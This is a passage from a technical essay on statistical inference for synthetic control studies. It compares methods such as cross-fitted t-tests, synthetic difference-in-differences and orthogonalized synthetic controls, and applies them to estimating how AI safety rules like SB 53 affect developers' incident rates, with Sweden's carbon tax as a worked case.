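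With the SB 53 record and K = 3, each block has 11 months. Suppose the three estimates are −1.4, −1.0 and −0.6. Their standard deviation is 0.4, and the square root in the formula is 1.06. Multiplying these by the multiplier of 4.3 gives 1.8, so the 95% interval runs from −2.8 to +0.8. The interval includes zero even though the three estimates look fairly consistent. Using ten blocks would cut the multiplier from 4.3 to 2.3, but each block would then have only three months, and a problem lasting half a year would affect several blocks at once.

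Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend three blocks. In their Basque example, three blocks gave an average loss of 760 dollars per person, with a 90% interval from 220 to 1,290. Two blocks gave a loss of 370 dollars, with an interval from a loss of 2,000 to a gain of 1,270. Such a minor choice halving the estimate is uncomfortable, and a researcher should fix the number of blocks, K, before seeing the outcomes.

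The method allows a safety rule's effect to follow any fixed pattern over time. It also works when some weights are zero, because the theory requires only that the fitted weights converge to fixed values. If the data are stable, those values don't have to be correct.

The simulations resembled the Basque study, with 15 years before treatment, 28 after and 16 donors. In stable data, 90% intervals from three blocks covered the true effect 83% to 86% of the time, which is decent for such a short record. Coverage was similar when all donors shared one trend, but it fell to 50% when half of them had a trend twice as steep and to 38% when every donor had its own trend. AI developers' incident rates probably resemble these last two cases, since usage and products are growing at very different speeds. A record of 300 periods largely fixed the problem when the weights satisfied the simplex constraint.

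The theory also rules out tied weights, because it requires that no combination of donors cancels out before the rule. The example with donors A, B and C fails this requirement, since half of A plus half of B minus C is always zero.

The relaxation method of Liao and colleagues breaks such ties by choosing the most evenly spread weights. A researcher could use those weights in the t-test, but the interval would then cover the effect only if they were the right weights. In case 2 of that example, relaxation gives each donor a third of the weight whichever month the researcher leaves out. All three estimates are zero, so the interval shrinks to the single point zero, although any effect from −2 to +1 is consistent with the data.

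### Synthetic difference-in-differences

Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues (2018), in *Synthetic Difference in Differences*, weight the months as well as the donors. Their estimate is

$$\hat{\tau}=\Big(\bar{Y}_1-\sum_{t\le T_0}\lambda_tY_{1t}\Big)-\sum_jw_j\Big(\bar{Y}_j-\sum_{t\le T_0}\lambda_tY_{jt}\Big),$$

where $\bar{Y}$ is an average after the rule and the $\lambda_t$ are weights on the earlier months that sum to one. The method chooses months in which the donors' rates best predict their rates after the rule, up to a constant. If chatbots in 2023 had little in common with the agents of 2026, the early months would get little weight.

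The donor weights only need to make the mix of donors run parallel to the treated developer, because the subtraction removes any constant difference in level. The fit also penalizes the donor weights with an L2 term. For California's tobacco law, this method gives an estimated effect of −13.4 packs per person (standard error 7.6), while a synthetic control with the same penalty gives −19.8 (standard error 7.7). Only the synthetic control estimate is significant at the 5% level.

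The normal approximation relies on having many donors, so that the shocks at individual donors average out. With one treated unit, the norm of the donor weights must be much smaller than $1/\sqrt{T_1}$, where $T_1$ is the number of months after the rule. For 14 months, $1/\sqrt{T_1}$ is 0.27. Nine donors have a norm of at least 0.33, which they reach when weighted equally, so no choice of weights could meet the condition. Another condition requires the number of donors to grow faster than $T_1^2$, which is 196 here.

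The standard error is another problem. *Small Samples and Short Panels* (2026) explains that of the three variance estimators Arkhangelsky and colleagues propose, only the placebo estimator works with a single treated unit. *Predictor Selection for Synthetic Controls* (2022) describes this estimator for an ordinary synthetic control. The researcher estimates false effects for randomly chosen donors, as in the placebo test but without the treated developer, and uses the variance of these effects as the variance of the real estimate.

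This works if the treated developer is as noisy as the donors. In the earlier example, the donor with a tenth of the treated developer's usage had a monthly rate with a standard deviation of 5.5, against 1.7 for the treated developer. If all the donors were that small, the placebo variance could be about ten times too large. A small treated developer among large donors would instead get an interval that is far too narrow. *A Design-Based Perspective on Synthetic Control Methods* (2021) gives examples of bias in both directions.

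The false effects are also related to one another, because each placebo developer is a donor for the others. *Identification and Inference for Synthetic Controls with Confounding* (2023) instead sets some untreated units aside as placebos and never uses them as donors for one another. More placebos improve the approximation but leave fewer donors. Setting aside four of nine developers would leave five as donors.

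### One, two or three adopters

The usual methods remain unreliable even with a second or third adopter. In the simulation by Alvarez and colleagues with 100 untreated units, the standard 5% test rejected a true null hypothesis 84% of the time with one treated unit, 35% with two, 22% with three and 15% with five.

A bootstrap over developers draws ten developers at random, with replacement, from the ten in the data. If only one of them is treated, 35% of the resamples leave it out and give no estimate. The others contain at least one copy of it, so its outcomes don't vary between those resamples.

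With two adopters, the researcher can resample them separately from the donors, but the average of two draws can only be the first adopter's estimate, the second's, or the midpoint. Each adopter's estimate comes up a quarter of the time, so a 95% percentile interval runs from one estimate to the other. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, and the donors add no noise, this interval contains the true effect only when the two errors have opposite signs, which is half the time. With three adopters, the interval runs from the lowest estimate to the highest and contains the true effect 75% of the time under the same assumptions.

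The jackknife recalculates the estimate after leaving out each unit in turn. With one adopter, leaving it out makes the effect impossible to estimate. With two adopters, the jackknife gives the right variance on average, but computes it from a single difference between two numbers. An interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors then covers the true effect only about 70% of the time, even if the errors are normally distributed. Covering it 95% of the time requires a multiplier of 12.7, which would make almost any interval too wide to be useful.

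Sign-change tests are more promising for a rule with several adopters. If the rule has no effect and each adopter's error is symmetric around zero, its estimated effect is as likely to be positive as negative. The researcher flips the signs of the estimated effects in every combination and counts how often their average is at least as large in absolute value as the actual average. The test allows some adopters' estimates to be noisier than others, which the placebo variance doesn't. According to Alvarez and colleagues, a 5% test needs at least six adopters, and a 10% test needs five.

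The White House accord has six signatories. If the estimated effect were negative for all six, only 2 of the 64 sign combinations would give an average as large in absolute value, for a p-value of 0.03. A single positive estimate could make the result insignificant. The test also assumes that the six errors are independent, but all six synthetic controls would use the same few donors, so one incident at Microsoft could push all six estimates in the same direction.

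The alternative is to estimate the adopters' noise from the donors, as the placebo methods do. Alvarez and colleagues describe a version for difference-in-differences that first estimates how noise depends on a unit's size and then rescales the donors' errors. Usage would be the obvious measure of size for AI developers, but the method needs many donors to estimate how noise varies with it. Alvarez and colleagues also suggest calculating a p-value with every method whose assumptions are believable and reporting the largest, which is safe if at least one of the methods is valid. With ten developers, the placebo test's p-value can't be below 0.1, so including it would rule out a significant result in advance.

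### What each method needs

The last column of the table assumes one treated developer and nine donors, with 34 months before the rule and 14 after, except in rows that need more treated developers.

| Method | What the interval or test covers | What must be large | Zero or tied weights | Do ten developers meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction intervals (Cattaneo and colleagues) | The effect in one period; the extension adds averages | T₀ | Zero allowed if the other weights are clearly positive; ties not covered | Partly: few enough donors, but a short record and a very wide interval |
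| Subsampling (Li) | Average effect | T₀ and T₁ | Zero allowed; ties not covered | Doubtful: subsamples of about nine months |
| Cross-fitted t-test (Chernozhukov and colleagues) | Average effect over the observed months | T₀ and T₁ | Zero allowed; ties not covered | Partly: usable if the developers share a trend |
| The same t-test with relaxation weights | The same, if the most evenly spread weights are right | T₀ and T₁ | Ties broken by a rule; the interval ignores the other solutions | Partly, with the same limits |
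| Synthetic difference-in-differences with placebo variance | Average effect | J above all, and T₀ | Zero allowed if the rest are well spread; a penalty breaks ties | No |
| Bootstrap or jackknife over developers | Average effect across adopters | Treated units and J | Depends on how the researcher fits each adopter's weights | No, with one to three adopters |
| Sign changes | Average effect across adopters | At least six treated units, and J | Depends on how the researcher fits each adopter's weights | No: six adopters would leave only four donors |

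## Orthogonalized synthetic controls

Most methods for estimating the average effect assume that the data determine a single set of weights. Fry developed one that allows for the three conditions under which ordinary standard errors fail: several sets of weights may fit equally well, some weights may be zero, and there may be more weights than months of data. He adjusts the estimate of the effect so that small errors in the weights hardly change it, without trying to measure those errors, and then applies a t-test.

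### Developers outside the donor pool as instruments

The method needs a third group of developers, untreated before the rule, that the researcher leaves out of the donor pool. Their incident rates serve as instruments, meaning variables that move with the shared forces but are unrelated to the other developers' own shocks. Fry first used left-out units this way in *A Method of Moments Approach to Asymptotically Unbiased Synthetic Controls*, to remove the bias that noise causes in ordinary weights.

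In the earlier example, donor F has the treated developer's sensitivity to a shared force and donor G has none, but noise pulled F's fitted weight from the correct 1 down to 2/3. A third developer, H, can serve as an instrument to correct this if it is as sensitive as F and has independent shocks of its own. H and the treated developer move together only because of the shared force, so their covariance is the force's variance, ω. The covariance between H and the mix of F and G is $w_F\,\omega$. The two covariances are equal only when F's weight is 1, however noisy the developers are.

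In general, let $Z_{1t},\dots,Z_{Qt}$ be the instruments in month t, one of which is a constant equal to 1. The correct weights and the true effect satisfy the following equations on average:

$$\frac{1}{T_0}\sum_{t\le T_0}Z_{qt}\Big(Y_{1t}-\sum_j w_jY_{jt}\Big)=0\ \text{ for every } q,\qquad \frac{1}{T_1}\sum_{t>T_0}\Big(Y_{1t}-\tau-\sum_j w_jY_{jt}\Big)=0.$$

Economists call these equations moment conditions. The condition for the constant requires the average gap before the rule to be zero. The last equation defines the effect, as usual, as the average gap after the rule.

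The method needs at least as many instruments as shared forces, because matching the mix to H alone can't guarantee that the mix has the right sensitivity to two different forces. It doesn't need more instruments than donors. *Identification and Inference for Synthetic Controls with Confounding* describes a version with more instruments than donors, so that the conditions can determine every weight, but Fry allows many sets of weights to satisfy the conditions, provided that they all give the same effect.

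### Choosing the weights and the multipliers

The researcher begins by finding the most evenly spread weights that nearly satisfy the conditions from before the rule:

$$\hat{w}=\arg\min_{w}\sum_j w_j^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Big|\frac{1}{T_0}\sum_{t\le T_0}Z_{qt}\Big(Y_{1t}-\sum_j w_jY_{jt}\Big)\Big|\le\lambda_w\ \text{ for every } q,$$

along with the simplex constraint. Liao and colleagues' relaxation method has the same form, but uses the donors' own rates in place of the instruments. A donor's shocks are also part of the mix, so the noise doesn't drop out as it does with H.

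Minimising the sum of squares breaks ties and lowers an upper bound on the variance of the final estimate. To set the slack $\lambda_w$, the researcher finds the smallest value that some set of weights can meet and multiplies it by the natural logarithm of n, where n is the smaller of T₀ and T₁. The SB 53 record has 34 months before the signature and 14 after, so n is 14 and the multiplier is about 2.6. A fixed formula leaves less room for trying different values until the result looks significant.

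The next step is to make the estimated effect insensitive to $\hat{w}$. If a donor's weight rises slightly, the synthetic control after the rule changes in proportion to that donor's average rate. The averages in the conditions from before the rule change too, by amounts the researcher can calculate. She therefore adds multiples of those conditions to the effect equation, choosing the multipliers η so that the changes nearly cancel:

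$$\hat{\eta}=\arg\min_{\eta}\sum_q\eta_q^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Big|\bar{Y}_j+\sum_q\eta_q\frac{1}{T_0}\sum_{t\le T_0}Z_{qt}Y_{jt}\Big|\le\lambda_\eta\ \text{ for every donor } j,$$

where $\bar{Y}_j$ is donor j's average after the rule. (Fry's paper prints a minus sign before the multipliers here, but his estimator and proof require a plus.) The multipliers may be negative. The same formula sets the slack $\lambda_\eta$.

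The corrected estimate is

$$\tilde{\tau}=\frac{1}{T_1}\sum_{t>T_0}\Big(Y_{1t}-\sum_j\hat{w}_jY_{jt}\Big)+\sum_q\hat{\eta}_q\,\frac{1}{T_0}\sum_{t\le T_0}Z_{qt}\Big(Y_{1t}-\sum_j\hat{w}_jY_{jt}\Big).$$

The part before the plus sign is the ordinary synthetic control estimate. The rest corrects that estimate for any pre-rule mismatch the weights didn't remove.

In an invented example, donor M's average rate rises from 10 incidents per million hours before the rule to 16 afterwards, and donor N's rises from 5 to 8. The correct weights are one half each, so the treated developer's rate would have risen from 7.5 to 12 without the rule. With the rule it rises only to 11, so the true effect is −1. The constant is the only instrument. Both donors' rates rise by a factor of 1.6, so a multiplier of −1.6 satisfies the condition exactly for both.

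| Weights on M and N | Gap before the rule | Gap after the rule | Gap after minus gap before | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | −0.5 | −1.8 | −1.3 | −1.0 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −1.0 |

The corrected estimate is −1 whichever weights the researcher uses. The cross-fitted t-test subtracts the earlier gap, which amounts to using a multiplier of −1 and is right only if the difference between the donors stays constant. If M's rate had risen by 60% and N's by 20%, no single multiplier would have satisfied both conditions, and the researcher would have needed a second instrument.

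### Why the estimate becomes normal

In an ordinary synthetic control, an error in a donor's weight shifts the estimate in proportion to that donor's rate. If the weights' errors are lopsided because some true weights are zero, the estimate's errors are lopsided too. In the corrected estimate, each weight's error is multiplied by the sensitivity that remains after the second step, and that sensitivity itself shrinks as the record grows.

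When the weight error and the remaining sensitivity are both small, their product is much smaller than either. Ignoring logarithms, Fry's bound on the weight error shrinks in proportion to $1/n^{1/4}$, and the remaining sensitivity shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the periods before and after the rule both become four times as long, the ordinary noise halves. The bound on the weight error falls by only 29%, so without the correction this error could eventually outweigh the noise. The product falls by 65%, so it becomes small compared with the noise.

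Similarly, errors in the multipliers do little harm because they multiply the conditions from before the rule, which average about zero at the correct weights. Statisticians call this approach Neyman orthogonalization, after Jerzy Neyman, who published the idea in 1959.

In a long record, the error that remains is approximately

$$\tilde{\tau}-\tau\approx\frac{1}{T_1}\sum_{t>T_0}u_t+\sum_q\eta_q\frac{1}{T_0}\sum_{t\le T_0}Z_{qt}u_t,\qquad u_t=\varepsilon_{1t}-\sum_j w_j\varepsilon_{jt}.$$

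Here w and η are the fixed values that the fitted weights and multipliers approach, and $u_t$ is the treated developer's own shock minus the mix's. Both sums are averages over many months, so the central limit theorem applies even if some weights are zero or tied. *Robust Inference when Nuisance Parameters may be Partially Identified* (Fry, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, notes that most of the uncertainty comes from shocks after the rule when T₀ is much larger than T₁, and from the period before the rule when T₁ is much larger.

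### A t-test that allows for an uncertain variance

To test an effect, the researcher also needs the variance of this remaining error, which is hard to estimate from a short record when shocks last for months. Fry uses K sine and cosine waves, each completing a whole number of cycles over the period before the rule and again over the period after. For wave $\phi_k$, the researcher repeats the averages in the estimate, but multiplies every month's term by the height of the wave:

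$$\Lambda_k=\sqrt{n}\left[\frac{1}{T_1}\sum_{t>T_0}\phi_{kt}\hat{u}_t+\sum_q\hat{\eta}_q\frac{1}{T_0}\sum_{t\le T_0}\phi_{kt}Z_{qt}\hat{u}_t\right],\qquad \hat{V}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Lambda_k^2,$$

where $\hat{u}_t$ is the gap in month t, minus the estimated effect if the month is after the rule. In a long record, each $\Lambda_k$ behaves like an independent draw from the same normal distribution as $\sqrt{n}$ times the estimate's error, so the average of their squares estimates its variance. The test statistic for a hypothetical effect $\tau_0$ is

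$$t=\frac{\sqrt{n}\,(\tilde{\tau}-\tau_0)}{\sqrt{\hat{V}}}.$$

In standard theory, K grows with the length of the record until $\hat{V}$ is exact. Fry keeps K fixed, which econometricians call fixed smoothing. The variance estimate then stays uncertain however long the record is, so the statistic follows a t distribution with K degrees of freedom. With K = 4, as in Fry's study of Sweden, a 95% interval is about 41% wider than one based on the normal distribution. It would be 18% wider with K = 8 and 62% wider with K = 3.

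A larger K gives a more precise variance estimate but also includes faster waves. A problem that lasts half a year contributes little to a wave that rises and falls every two months, so including fast waves tends to make the variance estimate too small. Fry chooses K with a formula by the econometrician Yixiao Sun that aims for accurate coverage. He cautions that p-values from small samples may be fairly sensitive to K and suggests checking whether small changes in K affect significance. For instance, a t statistic of 2.9 gives a p-value of 0.044 with K = 4 but 0.063 with K = 3. Changing K would also change the t statistic itself.

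### Sweden's carbon tax

Sweden extended its value-added tax to petrol and diesel in 1990 and introduced a carbon tax in 1991 (Yu, 2023, *Carbon Taxes and CO2 Emissions*). In 2019, the economist Julius Andersson studied the combined effect of these changes on carbon dioxide emissions from transport, using a synthetic control made from 14 other wealthy countries. He left out Finland, Norway, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom because they introduced carbon taxes or made large changes to fuel taxes, and Ireland because of its economic boom.

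Fry kept the 14 donors and used these seven excluded countries, plus a constant, as instruments. Andersson had excluded the countries because of tax changes and the Irish boom between 1990 and 2005. Those events don't affect the weights, because the method uses the instruments' data only from the earlier, pre-treatment period.

There were 30 years of data before the treatment and 16 after. The estimated effect was −0.29 tonnes per person per year, the same as Andersson's, which he put at a 10.9% reduction. The weights were slightly more spread out than his. Denmark still had the most, with 0.32 instead of 0.38. The methods disagreed much more about statistical significance:

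| Method | p-value |
|---|---|
| Orthogonalized t-test | 0.00018 |
| Cross-fitted t-test with three blocks | 0.009 |
| Placebo test using the ratio of gaps | 0.067 |
| Placebo test without poorly matched donors | 0.1 |
| Subsampling | 0.14 |
| Conformal test | 0.39 |
| End-of-sample test | 0.43 |

Sweden ranked first in both placebo tests, so these p-values are the lowest possible with 14 and nine donors, respectively. Both t-tests of the average effect reject an effect of zero, so the evidence for an effect doesn't depend on orthogonalization alone.

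mlsynth's *ORTHSC*, a documentation page for the software package, reports an independent replication. The package's optimisation routine found slightly different weights from Fry's code, but the estimates agreed to five decimal places. This is what orthogonalization should achieve. However, assigning the wrong countries to the donor pool gave estimates of −0.17 and −0.48. The method protects against small errors in the weights, but not against a poor choice of donors and instruments.

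Both programs print a 95% interval from −0.476 to −0.105, which doesn't match the p-value. The calculation omits a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, which is 4 here, and appears to use the multiplier for a 90% interval. Inverting the t-test correctly gives a narrower interval, from about −0.35 to −0.23, with a standard error of about 0.022.

The multipliers in this application are large, ranging from −22.4 for the United Kingdom to 17.9 for the constant. An average gap of 0.01 tonnes before 1990 would change the constant's term in the corrected estimate by 0.18 tonnes, more than half the estimated effect. The terms for the other instruments can offset this change, but the result then depends on large numbers cancelling.

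Denmark may also be a problem as a control because it adopted a carbon tax in 1992, although the tax exempted transport. Yu repeated the analysis without Denmark and made other changes. Her best estimate is that the carbon tax alone reduced Swedish transport emissions by 7.7%, compared with Andersson's 6.3%, so Denmark's tax probably doesn't explain the Swedish result.

### How often the test is wrong in simulations

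Fry fitted a factor model with five shared factors to the emissions data from before 1990 and used it to generate artificial datasets. The table shows how often each 5% test rejected a true null hypothesis (its size) and how often it detected an effect of −0.25 tonnes in every year after treatment (its power). The last row shows a method by Carvalho and colleagues that predicts the treated unit's outcome with a penalised regression.

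| Method | Size, 30 years before and 4 after | Power | Size, 30 before and 16 after | Power | Size, 60 before and 32 after | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalized t-test | 9.9% | 53% | 3.2% | 86% | 5.1% | 99% |
| The same without orthogonalization | 33.2% | 78% | 9.0% | 97% | 9.9% | 100% |
| Subsampling | 0.0% | 0% | 0.2% | 10% | 3.5% | 72% |
| Cross-fitted t-test | 12.7% | 50% | 11.8% | 88% | 13.5% | 99% |
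| Synthetic difference-in-differences with placebo variance | 6.1% | 48% | 6.6% | 79% | 6.1% | 94% |
| Penalised regression | 16.7% | 60% | 13.5% | 94% | 8.5% | 100% |

Skipping the orthogonalization step roughly triples the false positive rate in the two shorter designs. It also raises power, but that is expected of a test that rejects too often. With 16 years of data after treatment, the orthogonalized test has the highest power among the tests with false positive rates below 5%. With only four years, it rejects a true null hypothesis about twice as often as it should, so it isn't suitable for judging a rule soon after it starts.

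Across 5,000 artificial datasets with 30 years before treatment and 16 after, the estimates were close to normally distributed. They had slightly more outliers than a normal distribution, and a test of normality gave a p-value of 0.051.

Fry's 2024 version also compared power after adjusting each test's threshold to make its false positive rate exactly 5%. With 30 years before treatment, 16 after and a larger effect of −0.5, the orthogonalized test detected the effect 77% of the time, compared with 99% for subsampling and 98% for the placebo test. A researcher can't make this adjustment with real data, because it requires knowing the true error rate. Still, the comparison suggests that the method's advantage lies more in reliable p-values than in getting more information out of the data.

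The simulations also give some reason to doubt the very small Swedish p-value of 0.00018. The 86% power implies a typical standard error of roughly 0.06 tonnes, nearly three times the 0.022 in the actual study. The larger standard error would have given a p-value of about 0.01. With K = 4, the variance estimate could easily have been too low by chance. The t distribution accounts for this error on average, but I would not read much into the difference between 0.01 and 0.00018.

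mlsynth's *Orthogonalized Synthetic Control* reports another simulation, with eight donors, five instruments and two shared forces, which is closer in size to a study of AI developers. The true effect was again −0.25, slightly smaller than the standard deviation of the treated unit's own noise. With 30 periods before treatment and 16 after, the test rejected a true null hypothesis 7% of the time, which is within chance of 5% for 200 repetitions. Its power was 66%. Doubling the periods after treatment raised power to 88%.

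Both sets of simulations draw every unit's shocks independently, so the instruments are valid by construction. The simulations therefore can't show what happens when an instrument shares shocks with the treated unit or a donor.

### Later adopters as instruments for an AI rule

Fry's choice of instruments suggests that AI developers that can't be donors could still provide instruments. For example, Anthropic, Google and Meta can't be donors in a study of SB 53's effect on OpenAI because the law covers them too, but their incident rates from before the governor signed it in September 2025 could be instruments. Similarly, a study of the White House accord's effect on one signatory could use the other five for instruments. In both cases, the researcher would need untreated developers for the donor pool.

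The instruments' own shocks must be unrelated to those of the treated developer and the donors. In Fry's 2024 version of this requirement, the forces that link an instrument to the treated unit must be the same ones that link it to the donors. This could easily fail for AI developers. A trick for bypassing safeguards may work on every frontier model but not on a donor's simpler chatbot. The searches that followed the attack on Hugging Face may also have raised recorded rates at the treated developer and the instruments but not at an open-weight donor.

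Links between instruments and donors also cause bias. Suppose developer H builds its product on donor F's model, so a fault in that model raises both companies' incident rates. If the covariance between their own shocks is half the variance of the shared force, the covariance between H and the mix becomes $1.5\,w_F\,\omega$. This equals the treated developer's covariance with H, $\omega$, when F's weight is 2/3. Using H as an instrument therefore reproduces the error it was supposed to remove, and a shared force that later adds 3 incidents again creates a false effect of 1.

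Orthogonalization can't repair this, because the multipliers rely on the same invalid condition. In the example, the corrected estimate is wrong by 1 whatever weight F receives. A longer record doesn't reduce this error, and the standard error doesn't reflect it. The researcher can drop each instrument in turn, as Fry did with Ireland, whose removal made little difference. But if a single jailbreak affects all the frontier developers, removing one of them leaves the same problem in the others.

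Other instruments might avoid using up developers. Fry mentions past values of the outcome, but a jailbreak that works for several months would link those values to current shocks. Another option is a shift-share instrument, which combines an economy-wide change with each unit's exposure to it. *Synthetic IV Estimation in Panels* (2026) combines instruments with synthetic controls to estimate how refugees affected local labour markets, where regions were already on different trends. An AI version might combine the monthly number of newly published jailbreaks with the share of each developer's usage that they could affect, though nobody publishes those shares.

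Fry also outlines a version that needs no instruments. The researcher divides the months before the rule into blocks and requires the average gap in each block to be near zero. There must be at least as many blocks as shared forces, and the forces' averages must differ between blocks. AI incident rates probably meet the second requirement, since the products of 2023 and 2025 were so different. Dividing 34 months into three blocks of about 11 months would allow for at most three shared forces. Fry's main simulations don't cover this version, so its error rate in short records is unknown.

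When developers adopt rules at different dates, each adopter can serve as an instrument for another during the months when both were untreated. The four voluntary frameworks would provide 12 moment conditions, one for each ordered pair of companies. That may be enough to account for several shared forces, but every condition involving Anthropic would use only the six months between Claude's public release and Anthropic's framework. The never-treated donors would also have to stay untreated until the study ended.

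### How far a study of AI developers is from the theory

The method suits AI rules because it allows the shared forces to have different averages before and after treatment, so a law that arrives while harm is growing across the industry doesn't by itself bias the estimate. The t-test with held-out months requires those averages to stay roughly stable. Neither method is reliable if the treated developer adopts a safeguard because of its own unusually bad month, since the developer's shocks then no longer average zero around the adoption date.

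The effect must also be identified. In the example with donors A, B and C, it was identified in case 1 but not in case 2. C's earlier record was exactly half of A's plus half of B's, so in case 2 any multipliers that cancel A's later rate of 8 and B's later rate of 4 cancel only 6 of C's 9. The best compromise among the three donors leaves a sensitivity of 1.5 incidents per million hours, however many instruments there are. The formula for the slack would allow this, and the method would still produce an estimate and a p-value, so the researcher should check the smallest achievable sensitivity before trusting either.

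Fry's theory requires T₀ and T₁ to grow together and the weights to be sparse, meaning that only a few donors receive any. If s donors have nonzero weights, the following quantity must approach zero:

$$\frac{s\,(\log J)^3(\log n)^3}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With 10 donors and 16 periods, the figure is about 65 for each nonzero weight, so three donors with nonzero weights would bring it to 195. In the Swedish study, which has 14 donors, it is about 98 for each nonzero weight. More data makes the problem look worse at first. With 10 donors, the figure for each nonzero weight rises to about 131 at 400 periods, then starts to fall, but it doesn't drop below 1 until there are roughly 30 billion periods.

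The method may still work in short records. The condition describes samples that grow without limit and leaves out constants that could be small, and the test performed well in simulations based on the Swedish data. But the theory doesn't guarantee that the method works with 14 or 16 periods, so researchers can justify using it only by simulating data that resemble their own.

For SB 53, the simulation would need 34 months before the signature and 14 after, with Poisson counts based on each developer's actual usage. It should include problems that last several months and some that affect the treated developer and an instrument at the same time. If the test rejects a true null hypothesis much more than 5% of the time, the researcher shouldn't use it. She should also vary the number of shared forces, because she can't determine it from ten short, noisy series.

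If one of ten developers is treated and three serve as instruments, six remain as donors. The three instruments and the constant can handle at most four shared forces, and Fry's Swedish data appeared to contain five. For a donor pool this small, mlsynth's documentation recommends a placebo test or a conformal interval instead, although a placebo test with ten developers can't reject at the 5% level.

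## Intervals when the weights leave the effect itself uncertain

Fry's test requires all the admissible weights to give the same effect. When they don't, as in case 2 of the three-donor example, no method can find the true effect without assuming something more about the developers. A researcher can still work out the range of effects that fit the data, then allow for noise in its limits.

### Weights that change after the rule

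Even if the data from before the rule determine the weights exactly, those weights can be wrong after the rule takes effect. Suppose a treated developer's incident rate used to behave like half of donor P's rate plus half of donor S's, where P sells agents and S sells chatbots. If the developer moves some of its users from chatbots to agents, its rate without the rule might now behave like 60% of P's rate plus 40% of S's.

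Koo and Guo measured the resulting bias on artificial data based on the Basque study. When they matched on outcomes alone, the synthetic Basque Country was 48% Madrid, 31% Balearic Islands and 21% La Rioja. For the period after treatment, they moved 5% to 40% of the Balearic Islands' weight to Catalonia and the same share of La Rioja's weight to Asturias. The regions in each pair had been very similar before treatment. Over 1,000 datasets for each size of shift, the average estimate hardly changed while the true effect did, so the bias grew with the shift.

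*Non-parametric identifiability and sensitivity analysis of synthetic control models* (Zeitler, Vlontzos and Gilligan-Lee, 2023) studies a similar problem, in which the distribution of the outcomes' hidden causes changes. Koo and Guo point out that this analysis doesn't cover cases where the donors are so alike that the weights were unclear from the start. Their own method covers both problems.

### The effect closest to zero

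Koo and Guo keep every set of weights that satisfies the simplex constraint and

$$\Big|\frac{1}{T_0}\sum_{t\le T_0}E\Big[Y_{jt}\Big(Y_{1t}-\sum_k w_kY_{kt}\Big)\Big]\Big|\le\lambda\quad\text{for every donor } j.$$

This has the same form as Liao and colleagues' relaxation condition. Relaxation picks the most evenly spread weights that meet the condition, while Koo and Guo treat every set of weights that meets it as a candidate for the correct weights after the rule. The researcher sets the tolerance λ according to how far they think the weights may have shifted.

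Suppose that before the rule, P's rate alternated between 2 and 6 incidents per million hours, S's rate stayed at 4, and the treated developer's rate alternated between 3 and 5. Weights of one half each fit perfectly. With 0.6 on P and 0.4 on S, the gap between the treated developer's rate and the weighted average alternates between +0.2 and −0.2, and the average product of the gap and P's rate is −0.4. A tolerance of 0.4 on the size of that average therefore admits any weight on P from 0.4 to 0.6.

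After the rule, P averages 8, S averages 4 and the treated developer averages 5. The synthetic control is then between 5.6 and 6.4, so the effect is between −1.4 and −0.6.

The same tolerance allows many more weights when the donors are similar before the rule. If P had alternated only between 3 and 5, and the treated developer between 3.5 and 4.5, a tolerance of 0.4 would allow any weight on P from 0.1 to 0.9. With the same averages after the rule, the effect could be anywhere from −2.6 to +0.6.

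Write τ(w) for the effect that weights w imply, with unlimited data. Koo and Guo's target is the point in the range of these effects that is closest to zero:

$$\tau^*=\begin{cases}\max_w\tau(w) & \text{if every admissible effect is negative,}\\ \min_w\tau(w) & \text{if every admissible effect is positive,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For the range from −1.4 to −0.6, the target is −0.6. For the range from −2.6 to +0.6, it is zero.

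The target can't have the wrong sign if the admissible set contains the correct weights, because the true effect is then somewhere in the range. If the whole range is negative, the true effect is also negative and at least as far from zero as the target. If the range includes zero, the target is zero and has no sign.

They derive the target from a game, using distributionally robust optimization. The researcher names an effect c, and an opponent picks the admissible weights that minimize the researcher's reward. The reward is the reduction in squared prediction error compared with assuming no effect, which equals $2c\,\tau(w)-c^2$. If the admissible weights give effects between −1.4 and −0.6, naming −1 guarantees a reward of only 0.2, because the opponent picks the weights that give −0.6. Naming −0.6 guarantees 0.36, which is the most the researcher can secure.

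### A union of intervals

To estimate the target, Koo and Guo replace the expected values with sample averages and add a little slack for sampling error. The estimate may not be normally distributed, for the reasons that apply to ordinary synthetic controls. Their confidence interval comes from the following procedure:

1. From the data before the rule, estimate the average product of each pair of developers' rates. From the data after it, estimate each developer's average rate.
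2. Draw new values of all these averages from normal distributions centred on the estimates, with variances and correlations estimated from the data.
3. Using the drawn values, find the admissible weights that bring the effect closest to zero.
4. Subtract the resulting synthetic control from the treated developer's observed average, and build a normal interval that allows only for noise in that observed average.
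5. Repeat this 500 times, discard draws from the extreme tails, and take the union of the remaining intervals.

With enough draws, at least one should land very close to the true averages. For that draw, the synthetic control is nearly right, and the remaining error is the ordinary noise that the normal interval covers. The researcher can't tell which draw it is, so they keep them all.

The theory holds the number of donors fixed while the record grows, and in practice that number has to be small. With J donors, each draw contains

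$$p=1+\frac{J(J+5)}{2}$$

separate averages, and the theory relies on a draw that is close in all of them at once. The distance of the best draw from the truth shrinks only in proportion to $M^{-1/p}$, where M is the number of draws. With three donors p is 13, so halving the distance takes about 8,000 times as many draws. With nine donors p is 64, and it takes about 18 billion billion times as many.

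Even so, 500 draws can be enough, because the interval only needs the synthetic control's average after the rule to be right. In Koo and Guo's simulations with ten donors, the best draw came very close to that average.

The theory for λ = 0 requires a single correct set of weights, so it excludes exact ties. A researcher who suspects ties should use a positive tolerance even if she expects no change in the developer's business. The tolerance also can't be tiny, because Koo and Guo's bound on the estimation error grows in proportion to 1/λ as λ approaches zero.

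### Results in simulations and for the Basque Country

The main simulation had ten donors and 25 periods each before and after treatment. The donors had a correlation of 0.95 before treatment, and afterwards 0.05 of the weight moved from one donor to another. Koo and Guo computed a conventional normal interval using the estimator's true standard error, which no real researcher would know. Even so, the interval covered the target only about 90% of the time for some positive effects, and less than 90% of the time for effects near zero. The union of intervals covered the target at least 95% of the time, but was somewhat longer than an ideal interval that used the estimator's true bias and true standard error.

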